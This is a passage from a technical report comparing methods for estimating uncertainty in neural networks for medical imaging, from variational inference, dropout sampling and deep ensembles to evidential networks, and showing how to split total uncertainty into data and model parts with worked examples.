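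The posterior is impossible to calculate for a large network, because prior times likelihood must be divided by its total over all possible weights. If each weight could take only ten values, a network with a million weights would have 10^1,000,000 combinations. The posterior also has no simple shape, because good sets of weights lie in many regions separated by poor ones.

Markov chain Monte Carlo methods avoid computing the total by moving randomly through the space of weights, visiting each region in proportion to its probability. Given unlimited time, the sample is exact. Gillis and Trappenberg describe the most careful runs as a gold standard, and note that approximations requiring less computation often give substantially different results. Markov chain Monte Carlo requires too much computation for routine use.

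### Variational inference

Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q(w), usually a separate Gaussian for each weight, and adjusts q until it is as close to the posterior as possible. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Nobody can compute the divergence from an unknown posterior directly, but Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015), in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*, set out the standard way around this:

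log p(D) = ELBO + KL(q(w) ‖ p(w | D))

ELBO = Σ E_q[log p(y_i | x_i, w)] − KL(q(w) ‖ p(w))

The left side of the first equation does not depend on q, so raising the evidence lower bound (ELBO) lowers the divergence from the posterior by the same amount. The ELBO contains only known quantities. Its sum is larger when q favors weights that fit the training answers, and its last term penalizes q for moving away from the prior.

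In the brightness example, let q be a Gaussian with variance s². The terms of the ELBO that depend on s² are −ns²/2 − s²/2 + ½ log s². Their sum is largest at s² = 1/(n + 1), which is the exact posterior variance. The variance shrinks with more data because the ELBO has one likelihood term for every training case but only one penalty for differing from the prior.

Bayes by Backprop applies this to neural networks. Every weight gets a mean and a variance, which doubles the number of parameters. At each training step, the computer draws random weights from q, calculates the loss and adjusts the means and variances. To read a new scan, it draws several sets of weights and runs the network once with each.

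The random draws make training unstable. Valdenegro-Toro reports that training takes several times as many passes through the data and that large models do not converge. One cause is that all examples in a batch share the same random weights. Drawing separate weights for each example would help, but a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs would need a million random numbers per example. Kingma and colleagues instead draw the layer's 1,000 outputs from the distribution that the random weights imply. This takes a thousandth as many random numbers and also makes the training signal less noisy.

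Even when training succeeds, the Gaussians usually cover one region of good weights and miss the others. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, this is why such networks tend to understate model uncertainty and have done worse than deep ensembles in benchmarks.

### Dropout sampling

Dropout began as a way to stop networks from memorising their training data. At each training step, the computer switches off each unit with probability p and scales up the others by 1/(1 − p) to compensate. Dropout is normally turned off when the network makes a prediction, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on. They run the network several times on the same input, each time with different units switched off. The mean of the outputs is the prediction, and their variance, plus a constant for noise in the data, is the predictive variance. They show that dropout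 training is approximately a form of variational inference, in which q is a distribution over weight matrices with random columns set to zero. Any network trained with dropout can be used this way without retraining, which largely explains the method's popularity.

A single linear unit shows what the variance measures. Its output is

f = Σ w_i x_i z_i / (1 − p)

where z_i is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. Each factor z_i/(1 − p) has a mean of 1 and a variance of p(1 − p)/(1 − p)² = p/(1 − p). The factors are independent, so

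Var(f) = p/(1 − p) · Σ w_i² x_i²

If the unit has two inputs that contribute 3 and 4 to the output, the sum of squares is 9 + 16 = 25. The standard deviation is 5 with p = 0.5 and about 1.7 with p = 0.1.

The number of training cases does not appear in this formula and can affect the variance only by changing the fitted weights. If ten times as many scans lead to the same weights, the uncertainty stays the same. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove a related result for networks of any design, which is that duplicating every training case leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. In the brightness example, duplicating the nine measurements would reduce the posterior variance from 0.1 to 0.053. Their proof assumes that the penalty on large weights stays the same relative to the average loss. In Gal and Ghahramani's derivation,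 this penalty should weaken as cases are added, so the number of cases does influence the weights, but it still doesn't change the dropout rate.

In *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, Verdoja and Kyrki (2020) tested the formula with a network of 500 linear units that had to learn the mean of 3,200 numbers. The true mean was 10, and the numbers had a standard deviation of 1 in one dataset and 10 in the other. For both datasets, the formula gives a dropout variance of 0.05 at p = 0.2 and 0.20 at p = 0.5. The measured values were 0.058 and 0.076 at p = 0.2, and 0.214 and 0.249 at p = 0.5. The squared standard error of the mean is about a hundred times larger in the second dataset (0.031) than in the first (0.0003), but the dropout variance hardly reflects this difference.

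The formula also implies that if doubling all the weights doubles the output, the standard deviation doubles too. A network that sharpens scans could therefore give bright tissue wider error bars than dark tissue just because it is bright. Verdoja and Kyrki saw the same scaling in a larger, non-linear network. When they let its last layer add a constant and trained it on a constant output, its weights went to zero during training and the uncertainty vanished. They suggest using dropout only in the inner layers if the outputs vary widely.

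The method can still be useful. Dropout noise adds to the error during training, so the network learns weights that keep the variance small on the training scans. Training does not constrain the variance on unfamiliar scans. An uncertainty map may therefore rank the regions of a scan sensibly even when its absolute values mean little.

Users have to tune the dropout rate to get sensible absolute values for the uncertainty. *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* (2019) found that a rate of 0.1 worked best on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, but did badly on the much larger ImageNet collection, where the researchers used 0.05. The tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) found that the results also depended on training length and network size, and that dropout sampling was consistently poor at detecting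 unfamiliar inputs.

Some researchers dispute the Bayesian interpretation of MC dropout. *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021) points out that dropout gives probability to only a finite number of weight settings, four for two units. The resulting distribution always has several separate peaks, even when the true posterior has one.

### Variational dropout

Dropout can also multiply each input by Gaussian noise with mean 1 and variance α = p/(1 − p), instead of switching units on and off. For a linear unit, the variance formula stays the same. Kingma and colleagues show that this amounts to giving each weight a Gaussian distribution with mean θ and variance αθ². With a fixed α, dropout training maximises the ELBO under a prior that treats every order of magnitude of a weight as equally probable.

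Variational dropout also learns α by maximising the ELBO. *Semi-Supervised Learning with Variational Bayesian Inference and Maximum Uncertainty Regularization* (2020) names this as the main difference from Gaussian dropout. Learning α addresses the problem with fixed rates, because every new training case adds a term to the data part of the ELBO, so more data can reduce the noise. The learned rates also show which weights matter, since a weight with a very large α is nearly all noise.

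Variational dropout needs one training run, with some extra parameters, and several passes through the network to read each scan. Like other variational methods, it is limited because q has a simple form and describes only the region around a single solution. Tanno and colleagues use it for diffusion MRI, the example this report works through in full.

### Laplace and SWAG approximations

A Laplace approximation starts from a trained network and measures how sharply the total loss, including the term for the prior, curves around the final weights. The more sharply the loss curves in a direction, the less the weights can plausibly vary in that direction. The method then approximates the posterior by a Gaussian whose covariance is the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. In the brightness example, the second derivative is n + 1, so the variance is again 1/(n + 1).

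This matrix has a trillion entries for a network with a million weights, so practical versions keep only some of its structure or treat only the last layer as uncertain. The last-layer version needs no retraining and runs the network only once per scan. However, it takes the features from the earlier layers as given, so it can't distinguish a tumour from healthy tissue if those layers give both the same features. Gillis and Trappenberg rate this version as no better, or hardly better, than plain softmax probabilities at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

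SWAG (stochastic weight averaging Gaussian) records the network's weights as they fluctuate in the last phase of training and fits a Gaussian to them. To analyze a scan, it draws several sets of weights from this Gaussian. Gillis and Trappenberg report good calibration on familiar data, but the weights all come from one region. Combining the Gaussians from separate training runs closes much of the gap to deep ensembles, but it also requires training the network several times.

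### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble is the most direct method. It trains the same network several times, usually five, on the same data, with different random starting weights and a different order of examples. Suppose the five networks predict brightnesses of 48, 50, 51, 53 and 58 at a voxel. The prediction is their mean, 52, and the standard deviation of 3.8 measures the model uncertainty. This estimate is rough because it uses only five values. If the predictions follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 2.3 to 10.9.

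Training from different starting weights leads to different regions of good weights, which a single Gaussian cannot cover. Gillis and Trappenberg think this is why deep ensembles have generally been better calibrated than the Bayesian approximations and have done better on unfamiliar data. They add that the advantage narrows once each network is properly calibrated, and that using more than five networks helps little further. Five networks need about five times as much storage as one, and about five times as much computation for training and for reading each scan.

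Researchers have tried to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need by letting the networks share weights. In BatchEnsemble, each network uses a slightly adjusted version of a common set of weights, but Gillis and Trappenberg cite evidence that the networks end up nearly identical and detect unfamiliar inputs poorly.

Even fully separate networks can agree where they have no data. Osband and colleagues give an example from reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. If the program has never received a reward, all its networks may learn to predict zero everywhere, including in situations absent from their training data. To prevent this, Osband and colleagues add a different random network to each member of the ensemble. The random network stays fixed while the member is trained so that the sum of the two fits the data. The members then agree on the training cases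 and tend to differ elsewhere. For linear models with Gaussian noise, also adding random noise to each member's training answers gives exact samples from the posterior. Ordinary deep ensembles have no such guarantee, and a proof discussed later shows that their disagreement can fail to reflect model uncertainty at all.

### The cross-validation shortcut

nnU-Net, the standard software for medical image segmentation, measures accuracy by five-fold cross-validation. It divides the training cases into five parts and trains five networks, leaving out a different part for testing each time. This gives researchers five networks without extra training, and many treat the disagreement between them as the uncertainty of a deep ensemble.

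*Lost in the Folds* (Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 segmentation studies published between 2020 and 2025. Ten used networks from cross-validation, and seven of those called the result a deep ensemble. Only three of the 14 trained a standard deep ensemble.

The researchers then compared the two approaches using the same network design and training schedule. Each cross-validation network saw 80% of the training cases, while each member of the deep ensemble saw them all. The data were 19 MRI scans of the pelvis, 89 CT scans of the abdomen and 749 photographs of the retina, with between three and six experts outlining each image. The following results are for familiar test images, multiplied by 100, with cross-validation first and the deep ensemble second:

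| Measure | Pelvic MRI | Abdominal CT | Retina photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice (higher is better) | 84.6 / 85.2 | 93.5 / 93.6 | 93.1 / 93.2 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 19.3 / 16.7 | 19.6 / 18.3 | 19.9 / 17.9 |
| Pattern match with expert disagreement (higher is better) | 54.4 / 54.5 | 50.3 / 49.2 | 73.7 / 72.9 |
| Energy distance from expert outlines (lower is better) | 16.2 / 16.8 | 8.8 / 9.2 | 8.2 / 8.6 |
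| Average error when the least certain cases are removed first (lower is better) | 9.7 / 9.3 | 4.6 / 4.4 | 5.7 / 5.5 |

The two approaches differed most clearly in calibration, where the deep ensemble was significantly better on all three datasets. Cross-validation matched the pattern of expert disagreement significantly better on the CT scans and the retina photographs. The deep ensemble's uncertainty was slightly more useful for finding failures on each dataset (last row), but none of these differences was statistically significant. On unfamiliar images, such as retina photographs from another eye centre, neither approach was consistently better.

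Kirscher and colleagues recommend deep ensembles for calibration and failure detection, and cross-validation networks for representing ambiguity. The evidence for calibration is good, but the figures don't fully support the recommendation for failure detection. The experiment also can't show why calibration improved, because each member of the deep ensemble was trained on 25% more cases than each cross-validation network, which could have helped regardless of how the ensemble was built.

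The paper argues that disagreement between cross-validation networks mixes model uncertainty with the effect of missing training cases. This objection depends on how model uncertainty is defined, because the classic decomposition of squared error counts variation between networks trained on different datasets as part of it. The practical objection is stronger. Each of the five networks is trained on only 80% of the data, and any two of them share three quarters of their training cases. A deep ensemble avoids these problems but needs five training runs in addition to those for cross-validation.

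### Distance-based methods

Several methods need only one network and one run per scan. They measure how far the features of a new scan are from those of the training scans, rather than comparing sets of weights. They assume that the network's predictions are more uncertain for scans unlike those it was trained on.

DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification) learns a centroid, a typical point in feature space, for each category. The score of a category is exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance from the scan to the centroid and σ is a chosen scale. With σ = 1, a scan at a distance of 0.5 scores 0.88 and one at a distance of 3 scores 0.01. Unlike softmax probabilities, these scores don't have to add up to one, so they can all be low, which marks the scan as unfamiliar.

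DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty) uses the ordinary softmax output to measure data uncertainty. After training, it fits a Gaussian to the features of each category and treats a scan as unfamiliar if its features have a low density under all of these Gaussians. SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process) replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data.

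DUQ, DDU and SNGP all depend on features that preserve the differences between inputs. A network trained only to separate two diseases may discard everything else about a scan, and an unfamiliar disease can then have nearly the same features as a familiar one. To prevent this, DUQ penalises features that change too little or too much when the input changes, while DDU and SNGP limit how much each layer can amplify differences between inputs. Gillis and Trappenberg rate distance-based methods highly for detecting unfamiliar inputs, but caution that the results are sensitive to the network's design and training.

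### SegWithU: perturbing the features of a finished network

*SegWithU* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the uncertainty of a segmentation network without changing the network. The method treats an outline as unreliable wherever small changes to the network's features would alter it. A small added module with about 100,000 parameters takes the features from the last stages of the network and computes eight numbers for each voxel. It combines these numbers with eight fixed patterns of plus and minus signs, and each combination changes the category scores slightly. If the resulting probabilities vary a lot between patterns, the voxel counts as unstable.

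The module produces two maps. The first, the calibration map, makes the probabilities less extreme where the network is unreliable. The second ranks voxels by how likely they are to be wrong, which the module learns from the network's mistakes on labelled scans. Both maps are needed. With only the calibration map, the chance that a wrong voxel ranked above a correct one fell from 98.4% to 70.8% on heart MRI.

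The tests covered heart MRI, brain tumour MRI and liver CT:

| Measure | Method | Heart MRI | Brain MRI | Liver CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a wrong voxel ranks above a correct one | SegWithU | 98.4% | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| | Five networks | 98.1% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| | Dropout sampling | 95.5% | 96.7% | 95.2% |
| Running time in seconds | SegWithU | 0.23 | 0.54 | 14.5 |
| | Five networks | 1.72 | 2.63 | 39.5 |
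| | Dropout sampling | 1.25 | 2.96 | 90.4 |

The time savings are large, but the comparison with ensembles is less convincing. The five networks that the study calls "Deep Ensembles" come from a five-fold split, the shortcut that Kirscher and colleagues criticise. SegWithU was attached to a network trained on all the data. On the brain scans, that network had a Dice score of 0.63, against 0.60 for the five networks combined, so the ensemble started from weaker outlines. A standard deep ensemble might have closed the small gap in ranking.

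The liver test had only ten scans, and no test held out a particular scanner or hospital. The lack of a test on an unseen scanner or hospital matters more for SegWithU than for an ensemble, because SegWithU's module learns from mistakes on familiar scans. The module may predict those mistakes well but miss kinds that occur only on another machine. Fu and colleagues also advise reserving labelled validation cases for training the module, which leaves fewer for other uses.

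### Evidential networks

An evidential network outputs a distribution over probabilities in one run. With two categories, it returns two positive numbers, a and b, which define a Beta distribution for the probability of the first category. The mean is a/(a + b). The sum a + b is loosely the amount of evidence, and the distribution narrows as it grows. With a = b = 1, every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, as for a coin of unknown bias, and the standard deviation is 0.29. With a = b = 50, the mean is still 50%, but the standard deviation is only 0.05, as for a coin known to be almost fair. For more than two categories, the network uses the Dirichlet distribution, which generalises the Beta.

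Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) argue in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* that training labels do not contain the information a network needs to learn how wide its distribution over probabilities should be. Labels show how often each category occurs, so a network trained with an ordinary loss can learn the right probabilities. But the true probability for a given input is one fixed number, so the data contain no sample of different true probabilities from which the network could learn that width.

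The usual approach is to average an ordinary loss over the network's distribution. With a coin toss and the logarithmic loss, a network that puts all its weight on a 50% probability of heads has a loss of 0.69 whichever side comes up, while one that gives all probabilities equal weight has an average loss of 1.0. The less certain answer has the higher loss, and Bengs and colleagues prove that this is true for all convex losses, which include the common ones. The loss is lowest when the network puts all its weight on a probability of 70%, whether the data are seven heads in ten tosses or seven million heads in ten million.

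Developers therefore add a penalty, with strength λ, for departing from the uniform distribution. Bengs and colleagues prove that if λ is too small, the false certainty remains, and if it is too large, the network never becomes certain, however much data it is trained on. In between, the reported uncertainty depends on the choice of λ. The penalty applies to every training case, so its influence doesn't fade as the dataset grows, unlike that of the prior in variational inference. The reported uncertainty also depends on the coin's bias, because narrowing the distribution gains little if the coin is fair. A network can therefore report high uncertainty about a fair coin even after training on many tosses.

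The paper's simulation seems more favourable to evidential training than its argument is. With λ = 0.1 and a fair coin, the entropy of the best distribution fell from 7.4 bits after ten tosses to 1.6 bits after 100,000, where complete ignorance is about 10 bits. However, these figures fit a penalty applied once to the whole dataset. If it were applied once per toss, as in the loss that the paper criticises, the best distribution would depend only on the share of heads and would be no narrower after 100,000 tosses than after 100. Still, the proofs may not cover every intermediate value of λ.

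*On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) defines a loss that rewards predicting the right distribution over probabilities, but the link to ordinary training relies on knowing that distribution in advance.

*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) compared evidential outputs with a reference distribution and found that they were generally not faithful. The training penalty limits how much certainty the network can express, so the uncertainty values have no quantitative meaning. Many uses, however, only need a ranking. To detect unfamiliar inputs, for example, a network only has to give them higher uncertainty values than familiar ones, which probably explains why evidential networks do well at this task.

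*Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) tries to repair the training by changing the penalty. With five training images per category, this raised the chance that an unfamiliar image received a higher uncertainty score than a familiar one from 63% to 88%. But the score was one minus the highest category probability, which any softmax network can provide, so the gain is not evidence that the distribution over probabilities became more faithful.

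*Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) tested the original concern by training on growing portions of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. At some points, the evidential network's model uncertainty rose as the data increased. The model uncertainty from the paper's alternative method, which uses possibility theory instead of a distribution over probabilities, fell steadily. Model uncertainty should fall as data increases, but a steady fall alone doesn't show that the values are the right size.

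### Choosing a method

The computing requirements below are relative to those of one ordinary network. "Several" usually means a few dozen runs or fewer, and more runs give a steadier estimate.

| Method | Training | Network runs per scan | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational inference | One long run with twice the parameters | Several | Unstable in large networks; covers one solution |
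| Dropout sampling | One ordinary run | Several | Uncertainty depends on the chosen rate |
| Variational dropout | One run that also learns the noise | Several | Covers one solution |
| Last-layer Laplace | One ordinary run and a short calculation | One | Ignores uncertainty in the features |
| SWAG | One run with weights recorded at the end | Several | Covers one solution |
| Deep ensemble | Five runs | Five | Networks can agree and be wrong |
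| Cross-validation networks | None beyond the usual validation | Five | Each network lacks a fifth of the data |
| DUQ, DDU and SNGP | One run with constraints on the features | One | Unfamiliar scans can get familiar features |
| SegWithU | A small module and labelled scans | One | May miss mistakes unlike those it learned from |
| Evidential network | One run | One | Uncertainty depends on the chosen penalty |

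If there is enough compute for five training runs, a deep ensemble is the safest choice because it needs no special design and has the best record in comparisons. A group that already has cross-validation networks can reasonably start with those, as long as it describes them correctly and checks their calibration. They may be better than a deep ensemble at showing where experts would disagree.

Once a hospital has approved a network, retraining it may be impossible. Dropout sampling is then the easiest option if the network contains dropout, but its uncertainty values need rescaling on held-out scans. A last-layer Laplace approximation or a module like SegWithU also leaves the original network unchanged, and both are faster than dropout sampling. A distance-based method is more suitable for detecting scans from an unfamiliar machine when time is short, if the network can be trained with the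 constraints the method requires.

Variational dropout makes sense when a single network must give an uncertainty that can change with the amount of training data. Full variational inference is practical mainly for small models, where its instability is manageable. An evidential network is fast enough for almost any setting, but its uncertainties are informative only as a ranking, so it is a poor choice for error bars.

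## Dividing the total into data and model uncertainty

A variance output estimates data uncertainty, and the disagreement between several networks estimates model uncertainty. If each of those networks has its own variance output, a short calculation gives both parts, which add up to the total. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) describes two versions of this calculation, one that splits the variance of a quantity such as brightness and one that splits an entropy.

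### Splitting the variance

Suppose M networks predict the brightness of the same voxel, and network m predicts a mean μ_m and a variance σ_m². The networks can be members of an ensemble or runs of one network with dropout. To sample a brightness y from their averaged prediction, we pick one network at random and draw y from the distribution it predicts.

Any variance equals the average of the squares minus the square of the average. For network m alone, the average of y² is therefore σ_m² + μ_m². If μ̄ is the average of the M means, the variance of the averaged prediction is

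Var(y) = (1/M) Σ (σ_m² + μ_m²) − μ̄²

= (1/M) Σ σ_m² + (1/M) Σ (μ_m − μ̄)²

This is the law of total variance. The mean of the predicted variances is the data part, because it is the noise that would remain if we knew which network was right. The variance of the predicted means is the model part, because only the choice of network affects it.

For example, suppose five networks predict brightnesses of 0.70, 0.74, 0.66, 0.72 and 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an average predicted variance of 0.0030, which is the data part. The mean prediction is 0.70, and the squared deviations from it are 0, 0.0016, 0.0016, 0.0004 and 0.0004. Their average, 0.0008, is the model part. The total is 0.0038, of which the model part is about 21%.

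Variances have squared units, so Depeweg and colleagues suggest taking their square roots. The standard deviations here are 0.055 for the data part, 0.028 for the model part and 0.062 for the total. The two parts don't sum to the total because only the variances add.

The 21% is a rough figure. If the five networks are a sample from the posterior, the usual correction is to divide the sum of squared deviations by four instead of five, which raises the model part to 0.0010 and its share to 25%. If the means follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the model variance runs from about 0.0004 to 0.0083. With the data part held at 0.0030, this range gives a model share of 11% to 73%.

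The variance split also misses disagreement between networks that predict the same mean. Suppose one network predicts that a voxel is either healthy tissue with a brightness of 10 or a lesion with a brightness of 60, with equal probability, while another predicts a brightness very close to 35. Both means are 35, so the model part is zero, although a single measurement would show which network was right. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) recommends an entropy-based split for such cases because it accounts for the whole shape of each distribution.

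### Splitting the entropy

For categories, the corresponding equation is

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(p_m) + I

where p_m is the prediction of network m and p̄ is the average prediction. The entropy of the average prediction is the total, and the average of the networks' entropies is the data part. The remainder, I, is the mutual information between the answer and the weights, and it is the model part.

The table shows the split, in bits, for pairs of networks that estimate the probability that a tumour has a mutation.

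| Probabilities from the two networks | Total | Data part | Model part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 90% and 10% | 1.000 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| 60% and 40% | 1.000 | 0.971 | 0.029 |
| 54% and 46% | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.286 | 0.259 | 0.028 |

In the first four rows, the average prediction is 50%, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. When both networks give 50%, all of it is data uncertainty. When one gives 90% and the other 10%, each prediction is fairly confident, and slightly more than half of the total is model uncertainty, which comes from the difference between their predictions.

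Mutual information measures how much we would learn about the weights from the true answer. If we find the networks that give 90% and 10% equally credible, we have 1 bit of uncertainty about which to believe. If a biopsy finds the mutation, the first network becomes nine times as credible as the second, and the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits. A negative biopsy favours the second network just as strongly, so either result gives us 0.53 bits of information, which equals the model part. If both networks gave 50%, we would learn nothing from the biopsy about which to believe. Depeweg and colleagues show that the expected gain in information equals the model part in general, so labelling the case with the highest mutual information is expected to reduce uncertainty about the weights the most.

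The networks that give 60% and 40% favour opposite answers, but the model part is only 0.03 bits. Gillis and Trappenberg report a known weakness of mutual information, which is that it stays low when each network spreads its probability across the categories, even if the networks disagree. Some researchers instead compare every pair of networks and average how much their predictions differ. If they measure the difference with the KL divergence, the score can become extremely large when one network gives a category almost no probability. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure with an upper limit, avoids this but is less sensitive. Gillis and Trappenberg do not name a best measure, because the result depends on the networks and the type of unfamiliar input.

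In the last two rows of the table the networks differ by the same eight percentage points, but the model part is about six times as large for the rare category. An approximation derived in *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) explains the difference. When the networks differ only a little,

I ≈ ½ Σ Var(p_k) / p̄_k

where k runs over the categories and natural logarithms replace base 2. Dividing by the average probability gives disagreement about a rare category more weight. This suits the search for small lesions, where an increase from 1% to 9% matters more than one from 46% to 54%.

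According to *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024), the two splits roughly match when every network predicts a nearly bell-shaped curve of about the same width. The mutual information is then at most half the logarithm of the ratio of total variance to data variance, a limit of 0.17 bits for the five networks above. The two splits diverge when the predictions have several peaks or very different widths.

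### What the sums assume

Both equations hold for any set of predictions. Calling the terms "data" and "model" uncertainty also assumes that the noise model is right, the sampled networks represent the posterior, and the model class can fit the truth.

The data part is wrong if the networks assume the wrong amount of noise. Suppose they assume a variance of 0.0030 everywhere, but the true noise variance is 0.0010 inside a tissue and 0.0050 at its edge. The data part is then three times the true value inside the tissue but only 60% of it at the edge. Some of the missing noise may be counted as model uncertainty, because flexible networks can fit the noise at the edge in different ways and so disagree there. The data part also nearly disappears if the networks have memorised their training answers, as described earlier. Valdenegro-Toro adds that the data part is valid only for inputs like those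 in the training set, because the network learned it from those inputs. The predicted noise level is therefore unreliable for a scan from an unfamiliar machine.

Depeweg and colleagues fitted the same kind of model in four ways, with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, as the reference. One of the three approximations divided the uncertainty in much the same way as the reference, but the other two, including ordinary variational inference, did not. The division therefore depends on the approximation as well as on the data.

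In the linear unit described earlier, raising the dropout rate from 0.1 to 0.5 with the same weights multiplies the variance by nine. If the same happened to the five predictions above, the model part would rise from 0.0008 to 0.0072 and its share of the total from 21% to 71%, even though the training data had not changed.

Sampled networks can also be too similar. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* argues that a large network can behave like an average of many smaller ones, so that separately trained large networks agree. Suppose each of two large networks contains, in effect, both the small network that gives 90% and the one that gives 10%. Both large networks then give 50%. The total is still 1 bit, but the 0.53 bits of model uncertainty are now counted as data uncertainty.

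Christensen and colleagues suspect something similar in dropout and SWAG, whose sampled networks all come from one training run. In their tests on lung CT, throat MRI and retina photographs, the model part averaged less than a fifth of the data part, even on unfamiliar images and even with deep ensembles. The total was therefore almost the same as the data part. Multiplying the model part by a constant before adding it did not help.

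Whether uncertainty is labelled as data or model uncertainty also depends on what varies between the predictions. A Probabilistic U-Net with one set of weights might draw a full nodule half the time and an empty outline the other half. Treating these outlines as predictions from different networks gives a mutual information of 1 bit per pixel, although the variation represents disagreement between radiologists. Kahl and colleagues handled this for stochastic segmentation networks by swapping the data and model labels. Christensen and colleagues object that the swap has no formal theoretical basis. They average the outlines from each set of weights and then compare the averages, which requires at least two sets of weights.

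**The model class.** If none of the available networks can represent the truth, they may all share the same error, which is the bias described earlier. If the five networks also predict 0.10 too high on the training scans, the variance output grows to include the squared error, and the data part rises to 0.0130. The model share then drops from 21% to 6%. If the error occurs only on new scans, neither part includes it.

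A restrictive model class can even make the networks look more certain. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example with two categories of points on a plane. Every straight line that separates the training points by category puts a new point in the same category, so there is no model uncertainty about it. If curved boundaries are also allowed, some that separate the same training points put the new point in the other category. Measuring the uncertainty about which model class to use would require comparing all the plausible classes, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman consider impractical.

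Adding an input usually lowers data uncertainty and raises model uncertainty, because the extra information separates cases that used to look alike but also gives the network more to learn. A model-uncertainty share of 21% from a network that reads one type of MRI scan is therefore not comparable with the share from a network that reads four types.

### From an uncertainty map to one number per scan

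The calculation gives the total, data and model uncertainty for every pixel. To rank whole scans by one of these, most researchers average it over all the pixels. In segmentation, this average tends to rise with the size of the lesion, because much of the uncertainty lies along the border and a larger lesion has a longer border.

Suppose an image of 128 × 128 pixels contains a square lesion, and each pair of neighbouring pixels on opposite sides of the lesion's border adds 1 bit of uncertainty. A lesion 10 pixels wide has 40 such pairs, which gives 40 bits, and one 40 pixels wide has 160 pairs, which gives 160 bits.

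| Lesion width | Sum of uncertainty | Mean over the image | Sum divided by border length | Sum divided by lesion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pixels | 40 bits | 0.0024 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 40 pixels | 160 bits | 0.0098 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The predictions are equally uncertain at both borders, but the mean is four times as high for the large lesion. Christensen and colleagues warn that a detector using this mean could classify all large lung nodules as unfamiliar and all small ones as familiar. They therefore also tested dividing by the border length or the area of the predicted lesion.

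In this example the border length is the right divisor. Dividing by the area overcorrects, because the area grows faster than the border, and makes the small lesion look four times as uncertain as the large one. If the uncertainty filled the whole lesion, as it does when radiologists disagree about whether a nodule is there, dividing by the area would remove the effect of size. In Christensen and colleagues' tests, border length worked best for the lung nodules, and the choice made less difference for the other two datasets. Neither method works for an empty outline, which has no border or area. Christensen and colleagues divide by 1 in that case, which puts these images on a different scale.

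Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues (2026), in *Better than Average*, examined the common alternatives:

- **Highest patch:** slide a small window over the map and keep the highest average. This finds a small uncertain area but depends on the window size.
- **Average above a threshold:** ignore pixels below a fixed value. This score can fall when uncertainty rises. With a threshold of 0.7, two pixels at 0.90 and 0.65 score 0.90. If both rise by 0.10, the second pixel now counts as well, and the score drops to 0.875.
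- **Average of the top few percent:** keep a fixed share of the pixels. Cropping away the background can change the result.
- **Average by predicted category:** use only the pixels that the network assigns to a lesion or organ. The amount of background no longer matters, but the score depends on the predicted outline.

They compared these scores on ten test sets of medical images, street scenes and farm photographs, mainly using dropout sampling. The plain mean was close to chance at detecting unfamiliar images in six of the ten sets and ranked last at finding poor outlines. The averages by category were among the best at detecting unfamiliar images. The best score for finding poor outlines was the average uncertainty of the n most uncertain pixels, where n is the number of pixels in the predicted objects.

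The plain mean did very well in one test, where the unfamiliar images showed malignant lung nodules and the familiar ones benign nodules. Guarino and colleagues attribute this partly to the malignant nodules being larger. The mean may therefore have detected size as much as unfamiliarity, and it could miss a small malignant nodule.

No score was best in every case. Guarino and colleagues also combined several scores by learning which combinations are normal for familiar images and flagging unusual ones. This was reliable across most datasets but needs a large and representative set of familiar images. *U-SEG* (2026), another comparison of segmentation methods, reached a different conclusion about simple scores and found that image-level aggregation was the best choice overall. Kahl and colleagues recommend trying several scores on one's own data, since this requires no retraining. The test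 scans should include lesions of all sizes, because otherwise a score that only measures lesion size could look good.

The choice of score also affects whether data and model uncertainty still add up to the total. Taking the mean or sum of each map preserves this split, as does dividing all three maps by the same border length or area. Taking the highest patch from each map does not, because the patch with the most data uncertainty may be in a different place from the one with the most model uncertainty. Summing the pixel variances does not give the variance of a lesion's size, as the earlier nodule example showed for areas. The diffusion MRI case shows how to carry the split through to a derived measurement.

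### What each part is meant to prompt

A large model part is a reason to collect more training scans like the one in question, and a large data part is a reason to get a better measurement. The split also shows how much each action could achieve. For the five networks above, unlimited training data would at best remove the model part, reducing the standard deviation by 11%, from 0.062 to 0.055. Most of the uncertainty would remain, so a better scan is more promising. If the model share were 79% instead of 21%, the same training data could cut the standard deviation by more than half.

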